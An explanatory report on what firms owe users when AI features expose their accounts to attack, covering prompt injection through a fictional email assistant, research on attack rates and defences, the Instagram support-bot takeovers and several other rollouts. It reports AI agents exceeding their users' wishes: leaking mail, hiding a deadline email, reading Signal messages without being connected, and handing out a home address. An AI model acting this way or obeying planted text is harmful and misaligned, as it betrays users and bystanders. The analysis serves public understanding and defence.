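# What firms owe users when new AI features expose their accounts and data to attack without their choice

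## How can an AI feature expose people who never chose it?

A large language model is a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting what is likely to come next. In the past few years, firms have built these models into services that people already used for other purposes, such as mailboxes, office software, web browsers, social networks and customer support. Some of the new features only write text, like a summary of an email thread, while others can send messages, delete files or change account settings. The deployer is the firm that adds a feature to its service. The model developer is the firm that trained the underlying model, and it may be the same company.

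Every addition to a service gives attackers something new to try. The usual definition of a system's attack surface, from the glossary of the US standards agency NIST, is the set of points on its boundary where an attacker can try to get in, have an effect or take data out. A new web form adds a few such points, and an engineer can specify what each field may contain. But an assistant that reads email takes in whatever anyone sends, which creates an opening into the account of every person it serves, including those who never wanted an assistant.

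### One email, step by step

An agentic feature is an AI feature that can take actions as well as produce text. *Agentic AI*, a guide for Australian organisations by the law firm Mallesons, separates workflows, where programmers fix the steps beforehand, from true agents, where the model picks each next step. This distinction matters less to the person exposed than which tools the feature can use, because even a fixed workflow can send the wrong email if it has permission to send email.

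Here, security engineers worry most about prompt injection, in which someone plants text in an email, web page or file and an AI system wrongly treats it as an instruction. The text may be invisible to a human reader. Fortune (2025) gave the examples of an agent sharing its user's emails or draining a bank account because of a page it visited. People often confuse this with jailbreaking, in which a user tries to get a chatbot to break its rules. In a prompt injection of this kind, the user is the victim and may have done nothing unusual.

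Suppose a fictional mail provider, Postbox, adds an assistant to every account. The assistant summarises new mail each morning and can search the whole mailbox and send replies. Ana has had her account for twelve years, and it holds bank statements, a lease, letters from a clinic and password-reset emails from other services. A stranger sends her what looks like a newsletter, but part of its text is meant for the assistant rather than for her.

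In the morning, Ana asks for her summary. Postbox's software combines the provider's standing instructions, Ana's request and the text of the new messages into one passage and sends it to the model. The model follows the stranger's text as part of its instructions. It uses the search tool to find the bank statements and the send tool to email them out. Then it produces the summary, which lists a newsletter among the other messages.

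The server's records show Ana's own assistant sending mail from her account, as Postbox built it to do. Nobody guessed her password, and no malicious program ran on her computer.

OpenAI's *Understanding prompt injections* (2025) uses nearly the same case, an agent that answers overnight email and ends up sharing bank statements. Microsoft's *AI Application Security Series 1* describes a similar flaw in a real product, the company's Copilot assistant. Under certain conditions, one carefully written email could make Copilot leak limited internal data without the victim's knowledge. Microsoft has since fixed the flaw, known as EchoLeak. Such an attack may not even require Ana to ask for a summary. Adam Gavish of Google's security team notes in *Google Workspace’s continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections* (2026) that these attacks may work with no direct input from the user.

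The theft depended on three conditions that Willison (2025), the software developer who coined the term "prompt injection", lists in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to communicate with the outside. Removing any one of them from Postbox would prevent the theft. If the assistant read only notes that Ana had typed herself, the stranger could not reach it. If it could open only the newsletter, it would have access to nothing worth stealing. If it could not send messages, the statements could not leave the account, provided it had no other route out. Willison counts any tool that can contact an outside website as a route.

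Theft is only one of the harms, and some of the others require fewer conditions. An assistant that can delete messages, file them or change settings can harm Ana even if no data leaves her mailbox. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) includes a test scenario in which an agent sorting email marks a message about a critical contract deadline as read and leaves it out of the summary. The user misses the deadline and has no reason to suspect anyone. Any ability to act is therefore dangerous once strangers' text can steer it, and sending data out is just the ability that theft requires.

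### Why the model does not keep instructions and data apart

Older software had a similar problem, which developers have mostly solved. Many websites used to paste a visitor's text straight into a database command written in a language called SQL, so visitors could run their own commands by typing SQL. Parameterised queries fixed this by keeping the command separate from the visitor's text, which the database engine never executes. David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a post from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that language models have no such fix because they don't separate instructions from data. A model receives Postbox's instructions, Ana's request and the stranger's newsletter as one run of tokens (words or parts of words) and predicts the next token.

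Developers label the parts of a model's input with markers that show where the user's words begin and where outside material begins. The labels help only somewhat, because they are themselves just more input, and the model has to be trained to give them weight. In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) examined the internals of several models to see which speaker they attributed each passage to. They found that the models infer the speaker largely from how a passage is written, and tend to rely on this even when the label conflicts with it. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion about the speaker was lowest to 70% where it was highest.

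Developers could also change the design of the model itself. In a standard model, a token starts out as the same list of numbers whether it arrives in a command or in a document. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) applies a fixed rotation to those numbers when the token comes from data, so the difference is present from the first layer on. With no special safety training, average attack success fell from 14.7% to 4.9% on one standard test, but only from 45% to 36% on another. That is real progress on fairly small models, though many attacks still succeed.

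People also want these assistants to act on what their mail contains, which creates a difficulty that no labelling scheme removes. When a colleague emails Ana to ask for the agenda, a useful assistant finds it and offers to send it. The colleague's email is both data and a request that Ana wants carried out, and a stranger's email can have exactly the same form.

David C therefore prefers to think of the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program with high privileges that an outsider tricks into using them for the outsider. Ordinary confused deputies can be fixed, but David C argues that with a language model, designers can only lower the chance of an attack and the harm it does, and should expect some risk to remain. A system that cannot tolerate that risk may be a poor place for a language model. "May never be fixed" is a judgement about how current models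 work and could turn out wrong. But the post dates from December 2025, and a firm launching a feature after that had a public warning from a national security agency that it could not count on a fix.

### How often does it happen?

Dziemian and colleagues ran a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents built on 13 leading models. They counted an attempt as successful only if the agent took the harmful action and, in nearly all scenarios, its final answer also gave the user no clue. About 3% of attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with attack success rates ranging from 0.5% for the most robust to 8.5% for the least. The attackers had advantages that real attackers would usually lack, such as a view of the earlier conversation, and the researchers describe their figures as an upper bound on this kind of vulnerability, not a rate of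 real attacks.

Those models are also several generations old. In September 2026 OpenAI described its GPT-6 Astra as significantly more robust to prompt injection than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reported that training on more attack examples had left agents easier to hijack, and that a large set of examples may be one attack repeated. This fits Ye and colleagues' suspicion that current defences work largely by recognising attacks they have seen before. *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns* (Poireault, 2026) reported that a researcher from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes widely used lists of software risks, still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" at a security conference in June.

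An attack that rarely succeeds can still expose many users of a mass-market service, because sending email costs almost nothing. If a message works on one mailbox in ten thousand (an invented figure), sending it to ten million would give the attacker access to about a thousand.

Attackers have been slower to use prompt injection than laboratory results might suggest. In November 2025 OpenAI had not yet seen significant use of it by attackers. In April 2026 SecurityWeek reported that a Google scan of public web pages for planted instructions had found pranks, search-ranking tricks and attempts to keep AI agents away, along with some malicious attacks. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that by October the security firm Barracuda had found phishing emails designed to work on both the human reader and the AI assistant.

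*Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (Coker, 2026) reports that practitioners ranked prompt injection first on OWASP's 2026 list for the third year running, although it would not make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. "Excessive agency", meaning features with more tools, permissions or independence than the job needs, rose from sixth place to third. OWASP attributes the gap between the ranking and the record to security teams' hard work at prevention, which means fewer clear cases become public. That may be right, but the count would also be low if few criminals had tried such attacks yet, or if victims like Ana never found out.

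### Four ways of not having chosen

Ana did not ask for an assistant, but Postbox turned one on for her and left her a setting to turn it off. This made the feature default-on, meaning that it runs from the start unless the user turns it off. An opt-in feature would have stayed off until she turned it on. Users like Ana can at least turn a default-on feature off, if they know that it exists, understand that it carries a risk and can find the setting.

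Other account holders can't turn off the feature that exposes them. Suppose Postbox also puts an AI agent on its help desk and lets it change the recovery address of any account. A user who has never opened the help page is as exposed as one who uses it daily, because the agent can change both accounts. The attacker doesn't need to hide text in anybody's mail and can just write to the help desk. Instagram users were in this position when attackers took over accounts through a Meta support tool that could reset passwords. Users can avoid the feature only by closing their accounts, though other protections on the account may still help.

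At work, an administrator usually buys the software and sets its limits. Microsoft tells these administrators that Copilot, with the right permissions, can reach a worker's emails, documents and Teams messages, and that the organisation restricts access and marks files as off limits. OpenAI likewise lets organisations control which features their members may use. The administrator may make a careful, informed choice, but makes it for the employer. An employee whose work mailbox also contains a sick note and a quarrel with a manager cannot easily decline the feature.

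The feature can also expose bystanders, people whose data it can reach through someone else's account. Ana's brother Ben once emailed her his test results. He has no Postbox account, has agreed to nothing and will never see a settings page. Companies have bystanders too. Microsoft explains that Copilot inherits the permissions of whoever uses it. If an employee has moved departments and kept access to the old files, the assistant can bring up those files, even though the people described in them had no say.

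One rollout can produce all four groups, and one person can belong to several. Which group someone is in matters because a firm in Postbox's position would naturally argue that its users accepted the risk. That is arguable for Ana, since there was a notice and a setting she didn't change. For the account holder without a switch, acceptance may amount to little more than having stayed with the service. For the employee, another party accepted the risk, and Ben never accepted it at all. Making the assistant opt-in would answer Ana's complaint but wouldn't protect Ben, because anyone he sent his test results to could still opt in with those results in their mailbox.

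Adding a feature without users' consent is not always unjust. Providers routinely change spam filters and login pages without asking, and each change alters the attack surface. If imposing a risk without consent is sometimes acceptable, something other than consent must justify it, such as the size of the risk, the benefit to the people who bear it or the care the firm took.

### Wrong, liable, or within a regulator's reach

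Arguments about these rollouts tend to conflate whether the firm acted wrongly, whether it owes anyone compensation, and whether a public authority can do something about it. The answer can easily be yes to one of these questions and no to another.

Suppose Postbox launched its assistant without testing it, and by luck no attacker noticed the flaw before engineers fixed it. Many people would say that Postbox wronged its users by putting their mail at risk. But a claim in negligence, the branch of law that compensates people for injuries caused by carelessness, would fail because nobody was injured. If Postbox instead took every sensible precaution and an attacker still got through, it may be blameless and still have to pay compensation, if its contract or a consumer statute guaranteed a result rather than just an effort.

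Mallesons' guide considers liability separately under consumer law, contract, privacy and negligence. Its discussion of negligence is chiefly about agents that can cause physical injury or property damage, rather than harms such as stolen email. The guide generally advises organisations to assume they will be liable for what their AI agents do, though this is cautious legal advice to clients rather than settled law. It cites a Canadian tribunal that rejected Air Canada's attempt to disclaim responsibility for misleading statements by its website chatbot, but Mallesons knows of no Australian case on AI agents as such.

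Ben has no contract with Postbox, and if his test results leak, he may be unable to show a loss that a court would recognise. A privacy authority might still act, because privacy laws commonly oblige firms to keep personal information secure whoever it belongs to. But a regulator's power depends on what its statute covers, and the same authority might have no power over a feature that handled personal information lawfully but let a stranger delete Ana's photographs.

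## What happened when Meta's AI support tool could reset Instagram passwords?

In the spring of 2026, attackers took over Instagram accounts by getting an AI support tool to send password-reset links to their own email addresses. Meta, which owns Instagram, had built both the tool and the recovery system behind it. The strongest evidence comes from the breach notices that Meta's lawyers sent to state attorneys general. Lawyers word such notices with liability in mind, but they also have good reason to get the dates and numbers right.

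### From launch to breach notice

Meta's *Making it Easier to Access Account Support on Facebook and Instagram* (2025) described an AI assistant, then being tested on Facebook, that would help people recover accounts and change settings. On 19 March 2026, Meta (2026) began a worldwide rollout and advertised that the assistant could reset passwords. Such actions were planned for Instagram but not yet available there. However, Meta had also started offering the assistant to people who could not log in to either service, beginning with some cases in the US and Canada. Neither an owner who has lost a password nor a thief who never had it can supply it, so a tool for locked-out people needs another way to tell them apart.

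Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter of 5 June to Nebraska's attorney general, calls the tool High Touch Support. A locked-out user could ask it to email a password-reset link. Meta's system should have refused if the address the requester gave differed from the one on the account. Instead, it sent links to addresses that had never been connected with the account. The recipient could then set a new password and log in, unless the owner had turned on two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides the password.

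The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) date the breach to 17 April and its discovery to 31 May, 44 days later. The entry lists 20,225 people affected, 30 of them in Maine. Meta disabled the tool and cancelled the outstanding reset links on the day it discovered the breach. It then required proof of identity before anyone could get back into the affected accounts. Meta gave 19 June as the date of its formal notice to users, nine weeks after the breach began. TechCrunch's *Instagram is alerting users who were targeted by hackers* (2026) reported that some users had already received warning emails at the start of June.

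Meta counted an account if someone had reset its password through the tool, it had no two-factor authentication and an outsider had probably logged in. The total is an upper bound because some of the people who logged in may have been the rightful owners, as SecurityWeek explained. ClaimDepot's *Meta Data Breach Impacts 20,225 U.S. Instagram Users* (2026) treats everyone in the total as American, but the Maine form requires only the total number of people affected.

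An intruder could reach the account owner's contact details, date of birth, photographs, private messages and linked accounts. Meta said it did not know what, if anything, the intruders had looked at. Its upper bound counts only stolen accounts, so it leaves out bystanders like Ben, who had exchanged private messages with the owners and could also have been exposed.

Meta told Maine that it was not offering identity-theft protection. Such protection would have done little for most victims, because it cannot recover a stolen username or undo an intruder's reading of private messages. But an impostor can use a date of birth and a phone number, and the notices list no other compensation.

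### Where the accounts differ

The flaw probably existed from about the time of the global launch in March, and a few people probably knew of it before the first takeover that Meta recorded. Engadget's *Meta's AI support chatbot made it ridiculously easy for hackers* (2026) reported a finding by the news site 404 Media that people on the messaging app Telegram had been discussing the flaw since March. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked*, from this week in security, called the abuse "months-long", although 17 April to 31 May is just over six weeks.

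Krebs on Security (2026) reported that word of the attack began to spread across several Telegram channels on 31 May, the same day that Meta discovered the problem. Meta may therefore have learned of it from the attackers' publicity rather than from its own monitoring, though it did not explain how it found out in its letter to Nebraska. The 20,225 takeovers over 44 days averaged about 460 a day, which might not stand out among ordinary password resets. But a firm can count links sent to addresses that have never been on the account, and every theft involved such a link.

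Early reports disagreed about whether two-factor authentication had helped. Tangermann (2026), in *Meta’s AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*, wrote that changing the email address let hackers complete the second login step. Android Authority's *Instagram accounts continue to be hacked* reported that Jane Manchun Wong, a former Meta researcher, said she had lost a secondary account that had the protection. Meta's letter contradicts this, as did the hackers who released a video of the method. According to Krebs on Security, they said it failed against every account with two-factor authentication. Their statement deserves considerable weight because people boasting about an exploit have no obvious reason to understate it.

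On 10 June Engadget corrected its story to say that protected accounts had received password resets but that nobody had taken them over. An owner whose password suddenly stops working may well conclude that someone has taken over the account, which could explain some of the conflicting reports, but not Wong's.

It is also unclear when the takeovers stopped. Meta's spokesman Andy Stone said on Monday 1 June that the company had fixed the problem. On Tuesday more users reported losing their accounts, and TechCrunch saw members of a Telegram channel claiming that the method still worked, though they were advertising stolen usernames at the time. Android Authority reported another claim from Telegram, that Meta had only removed a button and left the system behind it accessible. TechCrunch cautioned that the accounts might not all have been taken with the same technique. Meta was also sending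 out its own password-reset emails that week, which some users may have mistaken for attacks. If Meta did disable the tool on 31 May, as it told Nebraska, takeovers by this route were unlikely two days later. Apart from Meta's own statements, there is little evidence of whether they continued.

### A tool that "functioned as intended"

Most press coverage described the incident as attackers fooling a chatbot. The first report, 404 Media's *Hackers Simply Asked Meta AI to Give Them Access*, described hackers asking the chatbot to attach a new email address to someone else's account. TechCrunch reported that the attackers claimed to be the owners and the chatbot complied, with no Meta employee in the conversation. But Meta told Nebraska that the tool had "functioned as intended" and blamed "a bug in a separate code path" for the failure to check the address.

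These accounts are compatible. The attackers made their request by chatting, and the request succeeded because the check failed. If Meta is right, attackers could have taken accounts just as easily through an ordinary web form connected to the same code. Willison (2026), in *1st June 2026*, also thought that the attack hardly qualified as prompt injection, but he blamed Meta for connecting a support bot to the whole recovery process, which let an attacker take over an account with a single request. Cybersecurity experts told Reuters more broadly that technology companies give AI systems sweeping authority over tasks such as account recovery while people can still manipulate those systems, according to Inside Retail's *How the Sephora Instagram hack exposed Meta’s AI weakness*.

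Meta has a point that ordinary code, rather than a language model, should check who owns an account. Code can compare two email addresses, and nothing a stranger types into a chat will change the result.

But this makes the lapse harder to excuse, because firms already know how to check an address against the one on file. A firm whose model falls for prompt injection can at least say that the problem is unsolved. A tester who asked the tool to send a link to the wrong address would probably have found the bug at once. Meta did write in its March launch post that it was "rigorously testing" new AI systems, but that passage was about content moderation. Its letter to Nebraska does not describe how it had tested the recovery tool.

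The word "separate" also understates the connection between the faulty code and the AI tool. In the same letter, Meta wrote that disabling the tool had removed the vulnerable code path from production. Even if the code was separate from the chatbot, it was part of the feature that Meta had launched.

If Meta had bought the chatbot from a supplier and connected it to faulty code of its own, the supplier would have good reason to blame the code. Because both belonged to Meta, the distinction between them shows which team has to fix what, but it gives the victim nobody else to turn to. Meta decided that the tool should handle password resets and chose when to launch it. It was also the only party that could have tested the chatbot and the code together before the public used them.

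The distinction might still affect how much blame Meta deserves. Every large service has bugs, and shipping one by accident seems less bad than knowingly letting an unreliable model decide who owns an account. But how careful a company should be with its code depends on what the code protects, and here only one check kept strangers out of the private messages of anyone without two-factor authentication.

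### Exposure without choice

As with Postbox's help desk, owners who had never used the assistant were exposed too, because the attacker opened the chat. Meta says on its product page that only a user can start a conversation with the assistant. That is a sensible warning against fake support messages, but the user who starts the conversation may not own the account under discussion.

Meta built the assistant into both apps. The launch post, the product page and the press reports do not mention a way to turn it off. An ordinary off switch would not have helped, because a thief could still have used the assistant on another phone. A useful switch would have had to apply to the account itself and stop any support tool from changing its password, no matter who asked.

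Two-factor authentication came closest to letting users decline the new tool, since it stopped a thief who had already reset the password from getting in. But it is a general security setting, and Meta's launch post did not present it as a way to opt out. An owner who had left it off may be partly at fault, but leaving it off was not a choice to use the assistant.

Many of the likely targets joined Instagram long before it had an AI assistant, so they could not have accepted or refused one when they signed up. TechCrunch reported that some of the stolen accounts had short usernames, such as common first names and country names, which mostly went to Instagram's earliest users and are now bought by collectors. According to Krebs on Security, the hackers claimed that the names they took were worth more than half a million dollars in total.

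Other owners may have stopped checking their accounts. Attackers also defaced the Obama White House account, which had posted nothing since 2017. The Next Web's *Hackers asked Meta’s AI chatbot to hand over Instagram accounts* noted that Meta confirmed that hack but disputed that it happened through the chatbot. The hack may therefore not belong to this case, but Instagram must have many other dormant accounts, and a company blog post in March would not have reached their owners.

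### The case for automating account recovery

Meta conceded in December 2025 that its support "hasn't always met expectations". The security blog Cybersecguru, which Krebs on Security quoted, wrote that recovering a locked account could take weeks of exchanges with an automated ticket system. During those weeks, users lose access to their photographs and messages, just as they would if a thief had taken the account, and some of them are locked out because of an earlier theft. A tool that answers within seconds at any hour could help these people a lot.

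Meta reported that new account hacks had fallen by more than 30% worldwide in a year, and that the success rate for recovering hacked accounts had risen by more than 30% in the US and Canada. These figures are of limited help in assessing the assistant because they predate its wide launch and describe Meta's security work more generally. The second is also a relative change with no starting point given, so it could mean a rise from 20 recoveries in a hundred to 27.

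Meta could have kept most of the tool's benefit without skipping the check, by sending links only to addresses already on file. That would have failed people who had lost their old email account as well as their password, who perhaps most need a support agent. For them Meta needed another proof of identity, and it had already added an optional selfie video to its recovery process in December. Helping these owners does have to be weighed against protecting everyone else. But Meta has promised to check the address against existing account information before any reset, so it evidently thinks the tool is worth having even with that limit.

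Human support agents can be fooled too, though The Next Web argued that one would have verified the caller's identity first. Ian Goldin, a threat researcher at Lumen's Black Lotus Labs, told Krebs on Security that impostors also talk human staff into giving them access, and that AI bots are just as inclined to help. Before the chatbot, username thieves tricked owners into revealing their passwords or bribed insiders at phone companies. If Meta's explanation is correct, a human agent who typed the attacker's address into the same faulty system might have sent the same link.

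However, human agents are harder to fool in bulk. An impostor who deceives one agent has to start again with the next, who may be more suspicious, and an agent who gets a third strange request in one shift may tell a supervisor. A method that worked once on the support tool could work on thousands of accounts at any hour, and Meta advertised that the tool typically replied in under five seconds. A human team would probably have lost some accounts too, but it is hard to imagine one losing close to 20,000 in six weeks.

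Human staff also matter after a theft. Victims told 404 Media that they had no way to reach a person about their problem. CPO Magazine quoted a user who had spent six hours trying and complained that "one AI stole it and another can't fix it". Android Authority repeated unconfirmed reports that layoffs and reassignments had shrunk Instagram's trust and safety division by 60%, but offered no evidence that these cuts caused the bug.

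### Lawsuits, inquiries and a possible relaunch

By early December 2026, no lawsuit or public inquiry over these takeovers had come to light. In June ClassActionU, a website that recruits claimants, was inviting victims to join a possible class action. *Isgur v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2024), a case about hacked Facebook accounts, began before the tool existed. A federal judge dismissed the users' claims in January 2026 but allowed them to try again, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Defeats Claims in Hacked Facebook Account Class Lawsuit* (2026). In August the US senator Blunt Rochester (2026) wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, about a different AI security incident, in which a Meta model had attacked a real outside target during a security evaluation.

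Meta promised to fix the address check before bringing the tool back, and to review similar recovery systems across its services. It had not announced a relaunch by December, although it expanded a separate AI support assistant for outside software developers in August (Meta, 2026). In November Meta's product page for the consumer assistant still advertised password resets and help for people who could not log in. The page has no date and lists account actions on Instagram as "coming soon", so it may be out of date. An Instagram user could not tell from it whether a chatbot could again send a link to reset their password.

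## What do other rollouts show?

The Instagram takeovers came from one broken check at one company, so they can't show how AI rollouts usually turn out. The table below compares six other rollouts, ranging from a feature that Google allegedly turned on for every account to an app that people had to install themselves. "None reported" means only that nobody has publicly reported a victim.

| Rollout | People exposed | Default, and who chose | Flaw or complaint | Known victims | Firm's response |
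|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini in Gmail, Chat and Meet (Google, October 2025) | Account holders and everyone who writes to them | Google allegedly changed it from off to on | A lawsuit alleges that Gemini tracks private messages without consent | None reported from attacks | Denied training Gemini on Gmail content and denied changing settings |
| Recall (Microsoft, 2024) | Owners of certain new Windows PCs and people who appear on their screens | On in the first plan, later off until the user turns it on | Malware could read the stored screen history | None reported | Made it opt-in and delayed the release |
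| Experimental agentic features in Windows 11 (Microsoft, November 2025) | Everyone with an account on the PC | Off, but one person can turn it on for all | Microsoft itself warned of prompt injection | None reported | Published the warning and limited what agents can reach |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot (flaws disclosed in June 2025 and June 2026) | Employees and people named in company files | The employer decides | Both flaws could leak company data | None reported | Fixed the 2025 flaw, EchoLeak |
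| AI features in five browser products (September 2026) | Users who have a malicious extension | Part of an ordinary browser in two cases, chosen in three | The extension could take over the AI feature | None reported | All five vendors paid bounties; Google and Microsoft released fixes |
| Muse (Meta, September 2026) | Users and the people in their lives | Users install it, though some access was reportedly on by default | Exposed shared chats, unexpected access to messages, possible leaks of bank balances | Users behind 6,800 shared chats that researchers opened; leaks of bank balances unconfirmed | Suspended chat sharing, updated the Mac app and called other reports isolated |

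### Settings that users may never have touched

Gmail has a setting called "Smart features" that lets Google's AI assistant, Gemini, work on a user's messages. A lawsuit from November 2025, *Thele v. Google*, alleges that the setting used to be opt-in and that Google switched it on for all Gmail, Chat and Meet accounts on or around 10 October. According to National Law Review's *SILENT SWITCH?* (2025), the plaintiff says he never turned it on and received no notice of the change. Insurance Journal reports that the suit also alleges that Gemini could then reach every email and attachment in an account, and that users had to search through their privacy settings to stop it.

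The complaint also quotes the text beside the switch, which still began "When you turn this setting on, you agree". If Google did turn it on, users never made that agreement. Someone who saw the text later might reasonably assume they had turned the setting on years ago and forgotten.

Google's best-known reply was about AI training. After social media posts accused it of using people's mail to train AI models, it denied using Gmail content to train Gemini, National Law Review reports. But an assistant can read a whole mailbox without the mail being used for training, so this denial doesn't address the exposure. Google also told reporters that it had not changed anyone's settings and that smart features had existed for years, which does contradict the complaint.

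Both sides could be partly right. A user might have turned on smart features long ago to have mail sorted automatically, and Google might later have put Gemini behind the same switch. Google would then have changed no setting, but the user would never have chosen Gemini. This is a guess, and it would not explain the plaintiff's statement that he never turned the setting on. No court has yet tested either account.

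The lawsuit is relevant here because of how quickly a change of default can expose people. If the complaint is accurate, Gemini gained access to the mail of every account holder in about a day, including people who had already looked at the option and left it off. The lawsuit is about what Google does with private messages, and nobody has reported an attacker using Gemini to get into these accounts.

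Microsoft had a similar dispute in 2024, but before its feature reached most customers. That May, it announced Recall for a new class of Windows PCs. Recall takes frequent screenshots and makes them searchable, so people can find things they saw earlier. Microsoft planned to turn it on by default. Security researchers who tried early versions found that malware on the PC could easily read the stored history. Less than three weeks after the announcement, Microsoft made Recall opt-in and promised stronger encryption. It then delayed the release.

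Owners of these PCs therefore did get to choose, and nobody has reported a victim from the default that Microsoft dropped. Recall shows that a very large firm can change a default within weeks of criticism and still keep the product. The change did less to protect people who share information with Recall users. If Ana turned Recall on and opened Ben's test results, her PC would store a picture of them, whatever Ben wanted.

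### When somebody else turns it on

By November 2025, Microsoft was launching AI features more cautiously. It gave Windows 11 testers experimental agentic features that its Copilot Actions tool uses to organise files and send emails. Tom's Hardware's *Microsoft's new agentic AI features introduce new security risks introduced by AI* reports that these features are off by default. Each agent runs in its own limited account, logs its actions and needs permission to open the user's personal folders. Microsoft also warned publicly that malicious text in a document or on the screen could override an agent's instructions and lead it to leak data or install malware.

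This rollout is about as careful as any in the table, and its warning is unusually frank. But Tom's Hardware notes that turning the setting on enables it for every user of the PC. On a family computer, one person could make that choice for a partner who has never seen the warning. The partner's exposure may be slight, since only the person who creates an agent can use it. Still, leaving the setting off by default protects the person who first turns it on better than it protects the computer's other users.

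In an office, the employer makes this decision for everyone. Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in Microsoft's office software, had two widely reported flaws a year apart. The first was EchoLeak, the attack by a single email. Microsoft says the leak was limited to data the victim could already access. That limits the harm, but many employees can access shared folders and colleagues' files. Microsoft released updates quickly and names no affected customers.

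The second flaw came to light in June 2026. *A "critical" Microsoft Copilot exploit exposes AI gullibility* (Okemwa, 2026) reported that researchers had found a way to make Copilot expose company files, sensitive emails and two-factor authentication codes. The codes are the most worrying part because two-factor authentication had stopped the Instagram takeovers. Many services send these codes by email, so an assistant that leaks the mailbox leaks the codes too. One AI feature can therefore weaken people's protection against another.

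Copilot had two serious flaws in a year, but that doesn't show it is worse than its rivals, because researchers look hardest at widely used products and flaws in products nobody examines go unreported. Microsoft advises organisations to trust AI only with data they are comfortable letting it access, or "information you could afford to expose". Taken literally, this advice would rule out most work mailboxes, which customers buy Copilot partly to search.

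### One extension, five browser products

In September 2026, the security company Forever Security showed that a single malicious browser extension could take over AI features in five products: Microsoft Edge, Perplexity's Comet, Opera Neon, Gemini Live in Google Chrome, and Anthropic's Claude in Chrome add-on.

The Hacker News' *One Extension Could Hijack AI Assistants Across Chrome, Comet, Edge, Opera Neon* (2026) explains how the attack worked. Each product has a component inside the browser that can, for example, see the screen, open files and click links. This component accepts commands from one trusted web page that the vendor runs. Browsers let extensions change web pages, as ad blockers do, but do not let them control the browser itself. The researchers' extension changed the trusted page and used it to send its own commands to the component.

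A malicious extension is dangerous even without an AI feature, because it can change the pages its user visits. The vendors' AI features added risk by letting the extension do things it otherwise could not, and these varied a lot between products. In Chrome, the extension could read files on the computer and switch on the camera and microphone, but could not direct an AI agent. In Comet, it could read files, see the browsing history and direct the agent. In Edge, Opera Neon and Claude in Chrome, it could direct the agent but could not read local files.

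Users also differed in whether they had chosen to have an AI feature. Comet and Opera Neon are AI browsers, so people who install them presumably want one, and people add Claude to Chrome themselves. Chrome and Edge are ordinary browsers that hundreds of millions of people were using before the vendors added AI. It is unclear whether a Chrome user who had never opened Gemini Live was as exposed as one who used it daily. Every victim would also have had to install the attacker's extension, but someone who installs what looks like an ad blocker has not agreed to let an attacker use the camera.

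Google fixed the Chrome flaw in January 2026, two months before the researchers first described it in public, and Microsoft fixed Edge in July. A US government agency rated the Chrome flaw 8.8 out of 10 for severity and the Edge flaw 4.2. The other three findings rest on Forever Security's own account. The vendors paid for all five, from $600 for Claude in Chrome to $7,000 each for Chrome and Comet, which suggests they considered the flaws real. The Hacker News stresses that these were demonstrations and that nobody had seen real attacks of this kind.

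### Muse, an app that people chose

Muse is a personal AI agent that Meta launched in the US in September 2026. People install it, turn it on and decide which of their files, messages and other apps it may use, so using it appears to be entirely their choice. It has produced more reports of trouble than any other rollout in the table, and most of them involve no attacker.

Some problems came from permissions users did not know they had given. Paul (2026) reviewed more than two dozen internal posts in which Meta employees described unwanted behaviour, for the Reuters investigation *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface*. One employee wrote that Muse had reminded her to answer her sister's message on Signal, an encrypted messaging app she had never connected to it. A colleague replied that on Android phones Muse had default permission to read notifications, which often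 contain the text of new messages.

*Meta Muse плутає розмови та може розголошувати особисті дані* (Сизов, 2026) reports that Meta told TechCrunch its employees have different versions of Muse from the public and often see features that are unavailable elsewhere. This defence is weak for the Signal messages, because Muse's access to them evidently was not confined to Meta's own staff. Reuters, working with staff at Signal and at the AI Now Institute, a research non-profit, got Muse to read Signal messages on an Android phone and an Apple laptop. On the laptop, Muse used screenshots and Apple's accessibility settings. The testers had asked Muse to read the messages, so they reproduced its access but not the unprompted reminder.

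The reports about bank balances are harder to assess. Another employee wrote that Muse, which he used to check fishing weather and tides, had suddenly told him the balances of two bank accounts. He had never discussed banking with it and feared the balances were somebody else's. Meta's spokesman said many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts were hallucinations, or details the model had made up. Paul could not establish which explanation was right.

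The balances were exact to the cent, but a language model can invent $2,722.58 as easily as a round number. Meta also says that each user's agent runs on its own isolated virtual machine, a simulated computer in Meta's cloud, and nobody has publicly shown a break in that isolation. Invention therefore seems at least as likely as a leak. But "many" does not mean "all", and Meta could probably settle the question by searching its records for an agent that had read those two balances. It has not published the result of any such search.

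Muse's sharing feature made other people's private material visible. Each shared conversation had its own web address, containing a descriptive title and a random code. TechSpot's *Meta suspends Muse sharing after sensitive documents turn up in shared chats* (2026) explains that these addresses could appear in searchable internet records. Washenko's *Meta suspends Muse chats sharing feature after it left private details exposed* (2026) reports that researchers used those records to open 6,800 conversations, some containing internal company documents, and that Meta suspended the feature in October. The users had chosen to share these chats, but presumably with a friend or colleague rather than with anyone who could search the records. Nobody knows whether people with worse intentions found the chats before the researchers did.

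Muse can also do things its user would have refused. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes a man who had Muse handle a sale on Facebook Marketplace. Muse negotiated a price, gave the buyer the man's home address and arranged a pickup before he realised anyone was coming. He may have authorised this earlier without thinking it through, and Meta was still investigating.

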